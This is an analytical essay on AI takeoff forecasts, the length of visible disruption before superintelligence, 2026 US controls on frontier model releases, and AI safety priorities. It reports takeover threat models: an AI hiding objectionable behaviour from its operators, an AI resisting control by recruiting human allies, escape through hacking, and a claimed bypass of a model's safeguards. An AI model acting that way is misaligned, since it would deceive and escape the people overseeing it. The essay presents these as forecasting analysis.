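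Another participant wrongly inferred a 70% chance of a slow takeoff from Christiano's 30%. Christiano also gave roughly 10–20% to no singularity at all, and a similar figure to a single power halting growth before output had ever doubled within four years. If these possibilities are separate from his 30%, they leave only 30–50% for the slow takeoff he is known for predicting.

Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense of the words, and at about 85% under Christiano's output test. Changing the definition raised his estimate by about 15 percentage points without any new evidence.

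He gave the higher figure because of an argument by Rob Bensinger, who was summarising Yudkowsky's view. Bensinger argued that a four-year doubling comes first only if many things go right:

- AI that could double output is possible before the world ends.
- That AI doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years.
- Nobody reaches superintelligence by another route in that time.
- Researchers choose to build the weaker AI first.
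- Businesses use it intelligently across much of the economy.
- Regulators let them.

Yudkowsky confirmed the summary. Modest disagreements about each of the six conditions can produce a large disagreement about whether all of them hold. If the conditions are independent and each is 94% likely, the chance that all six hold is 69%. If each is 61% likely, the chance is 5%, which matches one participant's guess at Yudkowsky's probability of a slow takeoff.

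However, the conditions aren't independent. If weaker AI is useful and profitable for several years, researchers will want to build it, businesses will want to use it, and regulators will come under pressure to allow it. Multiplying the six probabilities therefore makes a slow takeoff look less likely than it is.

Other forecasters define a fast takeoff differently. Byrnes calls a takeoff fast if less than two years separate widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms work from the singularity. By that definition, a fast takeoff could follow decades of rapid growth driven by other kinds of AI. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff bad concepts and wishes people relied on them less. He has a good case, because Christiano, Kokotajlo and Byrnes could all watch the same events and disagree about whether the takeoff had been fast.

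### One observation, two conclusions

After the 2021 debate, Kokotajlo noticed a deeper reason for disagreement. AI had not yet accelerated the economy and did not seem about to. He recalled Christiano saying that if AGI came within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast, because a slow takeoff would need more time than that. Kokotajlo agreed, but he mostly concluded from the lack of economic acceleration that takeoff would be fast, while Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded that AGI was more than ten years away.

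Two people can respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. Suppose they both treat the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff as independent, and agree that if AGI were coming by 2028 with a slow takeoff, economic growth would already have sped up. They see that it hasn't, so each rules out that combination and rescales the probabilities of the others.

| Invented probabilities | A before | A after | B before | B after |
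|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2028 | 30% | 8% | 80% | 67% |
| Slow takeoff | 80% | 74% | 50% | 17% |

Forecaster A becomes much more doubtful about an early date and hardly changes his mind about takeoff. Forecaster B does the opposite. Both have seen the same evidence, and neither has made a mistake.

Suppose A learns that AGI will arrive by 2028. He had already ruled out a slow takeoff if AGI came that early, so he now has to expect a fast one. He may sound as if he now agrees with Yudkowsky, although he hasn't changed his mind about how takeoff works.

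In 2023, Christiano and Byrnes disagreed in a similar way about revenue. Christiano's version of slow takeoff implied that AI would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. He thought that anyone who expected a fast takeoff must expect weaker AI to earn far less, so every tenfold rise in revenue should count as evidence against their view. Partly because revenue and investment had risen, he had gone from 25% to 50% confidence that scaling up deep learning, the method behind language models, would soon transform the world.

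Byrnes replied that his belief in a fast takeoff didn't imply any particular revenue from language models, which he didn't regard as an early form of AGI. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which physicists don't doubt just because it doesn't tell them how quickly tritium decays. He thought weaker AI might become about as important as the internet and then stop. Christiano asked why it should stop at $1 trillion a year and not at $10 trillion.

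Suppose a fast takeoff were equally likely to begin during each tenfold rise in annual AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion. Korinek and McKelvey's figure of about $250 billion for American AI output in 2025 is nearly three-quarters of the way through those tenfold rises. With no takeoff so far, someone who began with a 30% chance of a fast one would now be at about 10%. Byrnes, who rejected the assumption that each stage is equally likely, would not have changed that estimate at all.

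Byrnes accepted that anyone surprised by language models should change their mind about something. Whether they should change their views on takeoff depends on whether superintelligence will be developed from language models, which nobody can yet check.

### What does Christiano expect now?

Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures on AI safety in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

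In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Patel's introduction describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much.

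*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to two recent pieces of evidence, the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month and METR's investigation of Anthropic. In Toronto, he argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026). He thought machine learning was a lot like mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power, and that it was attracting far more money and attention.

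Mathematics is the easier case because checking a proof doesn't require an experiment. METR's findings are more direct evidence about AI research, but they come from a single company.

Christiano's remarks are less clear about what he expects people outside the companies to see. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he described a scenario in which AI goes from relatively moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. He also warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and cause confusion. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. That would be an enormous disruption, but it wouldn't count as visible disruption in the sense used here unless people widely agreed on its cause.

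Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI research and will then rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labour they can apply to it.

In 2018, Christiano expected "crazy stuff" to happen before incredibly powerful AI arrived. He now describes a scenario with only a few months of warning after moderate effects, much less than his 2018 essay led readers to expect. But he presents it as a possible scenario, and his one-in-three chance leaves room for slower ones. Like A, he may also have kept his view of how takeoff works while moving the date much earlier. Mowshowitz thinks something like this is true, because he finds the world Christiano now describes remarkably close to one Christiano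 might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, world output almost certainly won't have doubled over a four-year period first. That would require output to grow by about 83% in the final year, assuming 3% growth in each of the previous three. The takeoff could still count as slow under Christiano's definition, which requires output to double over four years before it doubles in one. That could happen if superintelligence took years to build factories, or if people restricted its use. But all of that growth would come after superintelligence, so it couldn't serve as a warning.

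### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the software loop

In late July 2026, Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, brought their forecasts forward to 2027. Later in November, Kokotajlo said full automation was slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029.

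Kokotajlo doesn't expect the rest of the economy to keep up. He told Rodriguez that it would be far better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the reverse. He thinks that even if AI stopped improving now, it would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that forecast with little change.

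*AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, shows what he thinks would happen if governments blocked the software loop. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The scenario is a proposal, and its writers give it or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo therefore expects huge visible disruption if AI stays near the level of human experts for several years, but he doubts it will stay there that long unless people keep it there.

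Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same public evidence but gives the software loop much lower odds than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the main disagreement is whether AI can keep improving many times over with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world. He puts the chance of such an explosion over the next three years at 10–20%, compared with Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

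Both men say the gap isn't huge. If Erdil is at 15% and Kokotajlo at 55%, evidence about seven times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move Erdil to 55%. A few years of experiments with automated researchers could plausibly provide evidence that strong.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2021 | Output doubles in one year without first doubling over four | About 30% |
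| Kokotajlo | 2021 | The same | About 85% |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Software-only explosion within about three years | Over 50% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | 10–20% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 33% |
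| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

None of the 2026 figures is about economic output, so we can't tell from comparing them with the 2021 figures whether anyone has changed their mind about slow takeoff. Christiano's 33% is also conditional on nobody slowing down, so it isn't an overall forecast.

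### Each view in the formula

The period of visible disruption is L + T − D, where L is the time from potentially disruptive AI to automated AI research, T is the time from there to superintelligence, and D is the diffusion lag. The table lists plausible values for each view, in years. Values marked with an asterisk come from a source, and the others are invented. The last two columns keep each view's L and T but use the same lag for every view.

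| View | L | T | D | Visible disruption | If D is 0.5 | If D is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted world | 3* | 1* | 2 | 2 years | 3.5 years | None |
| AI Futures Project | 2 | 0.3* | 3 | None | 1.8 years | None |
| Ordinary-looking world | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | None | 1 year | None |
| Erdil | 14* | 2 | 5 | 11 years | 15.5 years | 6 years |
| Normal technology | 30 | 10 | 20* | 20 years | 39.5 years | 30 years |

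The values for the disrupted world are Davidson's, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports them, but his three years run until AI can do every job, not only AI research. The AI Futures Project's T is the three or four months between automated AI research and superintelligence in *AI 2027*. As Lifland and Kokotajlo note, that scenario takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence, but most of that year falls before T begins. Erdil's L runs from 2026 to his median date for full automation. The lag for normal technology represents the "decades" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though they would reject the idea of a T that ends in superintelligence.

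A one-year change in any of the three quantities changes the result by one year, so the quantity that matters most is the one people are least sure about. Starting from 3 + 1 − 2, each can be varied in turn:

| Quantity | Range in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 to 12.5, covering the middle 80% of runs of Davidson's model | −0.2 to 11.5 |
| T | 0.3, as in *AI 2027*, to 5, a slow case that Trammell's limits would allow | 1.3 to 6 |
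| D | 0.5, for criminals, to 10, Astral Codex Ten's median for half of knowledge work | 3.5 to −6 |

Among forecasters as a whole, L affects the result most, but it matters much less among people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who dates the first potentially disruptive AI to the end of 2025 and superintelligence to the end of 2028 has fixed L + T at three years. The length of the disrupted period then depends only on the lag, D, and not on how those three years divide between L and T. If the lag is six months, this person should expect two and a half years of visible disruption. If it is ten years, they should expect none.

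That may explain why people with nearly identical dates describe such different worlds. One is thinking about cyberattacks and another about hospital staffing.

D is the lag for AI short of superintelligence. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three beliefs that many people in AI safety hold together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The last belief is about the lag after superintelligence arrives, so slow adoption of today's AI doesn't contradict it.

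A forecaster can also expect superintelligence soon while being unimpressed by the AI of 2026. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think current systems could automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities. On his view, L may barely have started, which would leave little time for a disrupted period even if firms adopt AI quickly.

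### Facts, definitions and prior expectations

Some of these disagreements will shrink as evidence arrives. Clearer wording would resolve others, and a few may last until superintelligence exists or has failed to appear.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| How far can AI improve on a fixed stock of chips? | Fact | Results from larger and larger teams of automated researchers |
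| How long do firms and regulators take to use a new ability? | Fact, though policy can change the answer | Repeated studies of one occupation, from adoption to finished products |
| When does L begin? | Definition | Agreement on which effects count as large |
| Does "fast takeoff" refer to output, abilities or loss of control? | Definition | Forecasts that name the event and the date |
| Will superintelligence grow out of language models? | Fact, but mainly prior expectations until someone builds it | Whether automated researchers keep improving current methods or need new ones |
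| Does a calm economy mean a late arrival or a sudden one? | Prior expectations | Strong independent evidence about the date |

Evidence from autumn 2026 about when superintelligence might arrive has already affected forecasts. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed widely about takeoff in 2021, but both now see a substantial chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, without having had to settle that disagreement.

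Patel asked Kokotajlo and Erdil for predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop. If Erdil's predictions come true, they won't count against Kokotajlo, since anyone who expects superintelligence should expect those things too. But if 2027 ends with AI companies still relying on human researchers, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the year he thought most likely, and Erdil's longer L will look better.

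## Does visible disruption change how AI is governed?

People who hope for a disrupted period before superintelligence usually hope it will serve as a warning. In his 2018 essay, Christiano expected a slow takeoff to give policymakers time to understand AI and respond to it, though perhaps only a few years. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly argues in its textbook that a slow takeoff leaves time to correct any flaws in current safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful.

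For disruption to help in this way, several things have to happen in order:

1. AI causes an event or a change that is large enough to matter.
2. People notice it.
3. They blame AI for it.
4. They demand action, or officials act without waiting for them.
5. The action reduces the danger from superintelligence as well as the harm that prompted it.
6. It takes effect before superintelligence arrives.

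Responding to visible disruption with regulation takes time. Suppose AI's effects become noticeable two years before superintelligence. If people need a year to agree on the cause, legislators need nine months to pass a law, and an agency needs six months to write the rules, the rules will arrive three months after superintelligence.

### The lesson of Covid

Yudkowsky mainly doubted the fifth step, and he gave Covid as an example of a danger that people noticed without reacting as he would have. In his chat with Christiano, published in 2021, he added that the measures he favoured weren't even under discussion when politicians met. He asked whether Christiano's prediction of general alarm sounded like a line from a history book or like a world full of people who think like Christiano. He wrote that it is pleasant to imagine a big event that proves us right and suddenly puts all our favourite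 policies under consideration.

He also argued that the response to an event need not be proportional to its size. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people. He wouldn't have been surprised to learn that someone had flown a small plane into a building a year earlier and killed 100, but he thought such an attack would not have produced a thirtieth of the response. By the same reasoning, a series of small AI accidents might do almost nothing to change how AI is governed.

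Some warnings would appear only inside an AI company. Yudkowsky imagined a fairly weak AI that has begun to understand its situation and avoids anything its operators would object to. He expected the operators to be pleased with its good behaviour. He thought that if they did recognise the danger and stopped, somebody else would carry on. Such a warning helps only if it convinces every serious competitor.

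Covid is weaker evidence for his pessimism than he suggested, because governments imposed lockdowns quickly. That measure was ready to use because officials had known for centuries that keeping people apart slows an infection. Nobody has a comparably familiar measure for superintelligence, and what governments do after an AI shock may depend mostly on which plans already exist.

### Smoke without an alarm

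Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The usual explanation is that people hide their worry to avoid looking panicky, and each takes the others' calm as a sign of safety.

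Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the evidence that it is near. Even the inventors of a technology may not see it coming, and everyone outside the leading project knows less than they do. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

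The researcher Katja Grace (2021) accepted that embarrassment slows people down but denied that they need an alarm. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm rang and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. When a Woolworths shop caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had been reluctant to leave their meals. Alarms therefore don't reliably have the effect that Yudkowsky describes. Societies have also acted on the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any one moment when worrying became respectable. Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to join them.

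Her account fits the history of other dangers better, but it is reassuring only if there is enough time. The process took decades for the ozone layer. With AI, it may work if visible disruption begins ten years before superintelligence arrives, but fail if it begins only ten months before.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 gave some support to both of them. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have been an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that it meant general human-level reasoning was close. They hadn't, just as they hadn't with chess or Go. AI has since solved problems far harder than any in an olympiad. Christiano and Kapoor still draw different conclusions from those results, so the evidence remains open to dispute, as Yudkowsky predicted. But the American government had already changed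 its policy before those results, without an alarm or public agreement about what AI could do.

### How Washington began to control releases

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

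Until then, the Trump administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, and had rescinded Biden-era requirements. Within weeks, it shifted from speeding up AI development to restraining it, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Was it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | No, the company chose to |
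| 2 June | President Trump signs an order asking developers for access to top models up to 30 days before release | No |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | No |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone | Yes |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to a few organisations vetted by the government | Not formally |
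| 1 July | Anthropic restores access, a day after the Commerce Department lifts its controls | No longer |
| Early August | Officials reportedly complete the framework for testing models but don't publish it | Not formally |

Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a version in private on 2 June. BGR describes that version as scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

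In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The government would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and would ask their developers for early access. Trump also stated that the order created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought Trump had laid the foundations of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Trump couldn't have done that by decree alone, because compulsory licensing would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress, as an article in Just Security explained.

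Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying immediately.

The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, according to 9to5Mac. 9to5Mac also relayed that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had described only one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.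 According to Anthropic, the technique had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The reasons for lifting the ban are no clearer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Washington Examiner credits additional safeguards (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded the officials (*Trump administration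 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

By then OpenAI had accepted a similar restriction without a formal order. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default but was the best way to reach a wider release. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concluded from this that the government was not treating Anthropic as a special case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise concluded that a voluntary testing programme had become compulsory approval in practice.

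The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the August framework as "voluntary" in name only. The framework's rules remained secret, and in October Conner still couldn't tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a participating company could also share its models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

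### Was it hacking or jobs?

The evidence strongly suggests that officials were responding to hacking rather than job losses, which were too small that month to show in the national figures. The order uses a test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, and officials withdrew Fable 5 over a technique for finding software flaws. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* concludes that the administration is governing AI mainly through security policy rather than a separate regulatory system.

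A commenter on Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that export controls were also a convenient way to punish Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude. The feud may have made officials quicker to act, but it can't explain why they restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later.

When the order was issued, no wave of AI attacks had done great damage. British officials dated the marked rise in attacks to September, three months later. Washington became alarmed in the spring after a company described its own model and a rival then claimed to have got round the safeguards. So the largest change in American AI policy in 2026 came before the disruption it was meant to prevent, and it didn't depend on public recognition. A few dozen people with the right powers had to be worried, which is much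 easier to achieve than what the second, third and fourth steps of the chain seem to require.

The case is least encouraging at the fifth step. Officials controlled the release of models, but the software loop runs on models that a company may never release. METR's team found AI research at Anthropic still running at its faster pace in October, after the release controls had been in place for months. The ban on foreign employees applied inside the company too, so it could have slowed that research had it lasted. Testing a model 30 days before release does not stop staff from using it in the months before the test to build the next one. Holding models back also lengthens D for everyone else, so the public sees less of what AI can do when the companies' own use of it matters most.

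The two dangers partly overlap. To escape human control, an AI would probably need to break into computers, so a good test of hacking ability measures part of what makes superintelligence dangerous. Officials also learned that they could take a leading model off the market within hours, which would be useful in an emergency provided the public was using the dangerous system.

### What voters wanted

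American voters played little part in this. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by the political economist Andrew Hall (Free Systems, May 2026), showed that they view AI unfavourably but don't think about it much when they vote. In January, the polling firm Blue Rose found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but was still outside the top 20. When Fox News asked people in April to name the country's most important problem in their own words, at most 1% named AI.

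Hall also collected the AI bills that American state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Most dealt with immediate concerns, especially child safety and the use of AI in schools. Those about work mainly limited employers' use of AI to monitor staff or automate decisions about hiring and firing. He found no bill, in the states or in Congress, that prepared for mass displacement of workers or took a populist line against it. New York and California have passed laws regulating the most capable models (Pillsbury, 2026). But a bipartisan draft in Congress would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws, which could leave less regulation in force than before.

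Candidates in the 2026 midterm elections were bolder about data centres than about AI itself. Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed data centre construction, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium. Hall thinks there is a good case that much of this opposition comes from people who don't want a large building near their homes. Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York, drew the most attention for his AI policies, but Hall judged them less radical than what OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed. OpenAI had suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots.

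AI ranked so low among voters' concerns in the spring that gains or losses of seats in November are poor evidence of what the public wants done about AI. Voters angry about prices may well punish the same politicians as voters angry about AI.

Schools acted more decisively than legislatures. In September the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Parents and teachers could see the effect on homework, and school boards had the power to respond. Parents and teachers can't see automated research inside an AI company, and school boards can't regulate it.

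### Two points of unemployment

Hall distinguishes anxiety, in which voters tell pollsters that they dislike AI, from backlash, which includes demands for specific, punitive policies. He predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame.

Hall calls the number arbitrary but gives a reason for its size. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. Losing two points of the vote would have turned Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat, so a two-point rise in unemployment before 2028 would frighten politicians. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession, Hall would expect the Republicans to lose overwhelmingly.

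Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so a two-point rise would take it to 6%. That would put about 3.4 million more people out of work, roughly 16 times the number of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since 2023. Korinek and his colleagues modelled three paths to 2030. Only the extreme one includes a rise that large, and most of it would come after 2027, when some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. If Hall and those forecasters are both right, the backlash will come too late to affect that takeover, and possibly too late to affect superintelligence.

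The threshold could be lower. Hall himself cites the economist George Stigler, who observed that recessions change far more votes than job losses alone could explain. Later research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg offers an explanation: voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. Parents whose children can't find a first job may turn against AI even if their own jobs are safe. The employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI could therefore matter politically long before total unemployment rises.

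There are also reasons to think the threshold is higher, or that there isn't one. Hall's estimates come from ordinary downturns, in which output and employment fall together. AI might raise unemployment while output grows quickly, and he knows of no large modern American precedent for that. Voters might also blame a recession instead of AI.

He expects an angry public to demand moratoria on AI in particular industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, much heavier taxes and perhaps the break-up of the largest AI companies. Some of these measures would slow AI development, though people would demand them out of concern for their jobs. He argues that politicians in a crisis adopt whatever proposals are readily available, so he would like researchers to test better ones now. He suggests policies that take effect automatically, such as a commitment by AI companies to share their profits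 if measured unemployment passes a set level.

### When early calm discredits the warning

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects disruption to look much like earlier waves of automation at first. In this first phase, AI becomes better than people at some tasks, and the people who used to do them move to others. Lower prices raise demand, new kinds of jobs appear, and total employment holds up, although some workers end up much worse off. The second phase begins when AI agents no longer need people to manage them and are good at so many things that displaced workers have no other work to move to. Leicht suspects that about five years will separate the two phases.

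Both optimists and pessimists should expect the first phase to look normal, so a stable job market during it is no evidence against the pessimists. Policymakers will probably treat it as evidence anyway, and trust the experts who seem to have been right. Pessimists who warn about the second phase will then have the least credibility just when their proposals are becoming necessary. Leicht advises them to explain the two phases in advance and to press for better data on automation, including from AI companies, so that outsiders can recognise when the second phase begins.

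His argument is about jobs, and he doesn't expect AI's abilities to grow fast enough to merge the phases. If they do grow that fast, his argument applies more strongly to superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived within the five years, society would still be in the first phase. Officials would have seen AI create about as many jobs as it destroyed, and would have learned to discount predictions of something worse. Low unemployment and ordinary economic growth in 2026 already allow them to discount such predictions.

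### Ways disruption could make governance worse

A frightened government may try to get ahead of its rivals instead of slowing down. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Trump's order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The measures of June 2026 reflected both views, as officials kept two powerful models away from foreigners and made more use of AI in the government's own defences. RANE warns that the controls could slow American innovation and hand the market to Chinese competitors. If that argument prevails, the next scare could speed up development at home, with restrictions only on who else may benefit from it.

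Governments can also use emergency powers for other ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a government able to block an AI company's revenue can extract concessions from it, at first in the public interest and later, perhaps, about what a model may say. Secret rules make such abuse harder to detect. The confusion did have one useful effect, however. By the end of June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in technology companies longed for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. Published rules would at least let them plan.

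Disruption may divide the parties over AI. Most Republicans and most Democrats tell pollsters that the government should regulate it. Hall finds that they agree less on specific questions, with Democrats wanting more intervention in the economy. Democratic state legislators mostly write AI bills about surveillance and automated decisions, while Republican legislators mostly write bills about gathering data and planning for the workforce. These differences are still small, but Leicht fears that if a fight over jobs turns them into party positions, the parties will also divide over later, more dangerous questions on which they might otherwise have agreed.

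People can also get used to warnings. Grace collected messages from people who were ignoring fire alarms in airports, hospitals and underground stations, and several mentioned how often the alarm went off. Each AI incident that ends without catastrophe could similarly make the public less likely to heed the next. Leicht thinks this has already happened once, when early campaigners for AI safety exaggerated the near-term risk of misuse and lost credibility. Repeated incidents could instead build up concern in the way Grace describes. Which of these happens may depend largely on whether each incident is visibly worse than the last.

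Finally, people may act forcefully on the wrong problem. A moratorium on new data centres would do little to stop a software loop that runs on chips the companies already own, although it could slow research if experiments are the bottleneck. Rules that protect existing jobs could reduce the warning. Leicht expects political resistance to slow the spread of AI agents through the economy and to preserve jobs that no longer need a person. That would lengthen D without changing T. L would grow only if the lost sales made investors less willing to pay for the next model.

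## How does the answer change what AI safety work should prioritise?

People who want to reduce the danger from superintelligence have to choose what to work on before they know what the world will be like when it arrives. Someone who expects a few months of warning will plan differently from someone who expects years of upheaval. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that knowing which big changes AI will bring first would help people choose at least as much as knowing when AGI will arrive, yet the question has had much less attention.

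### Three paths

One of three possible histories that Forethought sketches is a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and institutions much like today's suddenly face superintelligence. People's main job on this path would be to make the superintelligence safe, because most other problems could wait until it was able to help with them. Forethought's priority would therefore be preparing to automate safety research. Preparing a coordinated slowdown might also be worthwhile, because it could lengthen the critical period.

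In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on larger and larger tasks and speeds up growth in many industries. Some people become trillionaires while many others lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error how to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI is a much bigger political issue. Plans that need strong political support may be realistic by then, but governments may also have fallen behind private companies. Forethought would work out technical and legal rules for AI agents, and plan for the possibility that a small group captures a government or that a government stops serving its citizens.

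On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Rival governments could share an accurate understanding of the danger and agree on measures they could not negotiate today if this goes well, but people's AI assistants could mislead them if it goes badly. Forethought would lay the groundwork now for ambitious coordination and look for ways to measure which tools are trustworthy. It would rely less on plans that assume people will keep making collective decisions as they do today.

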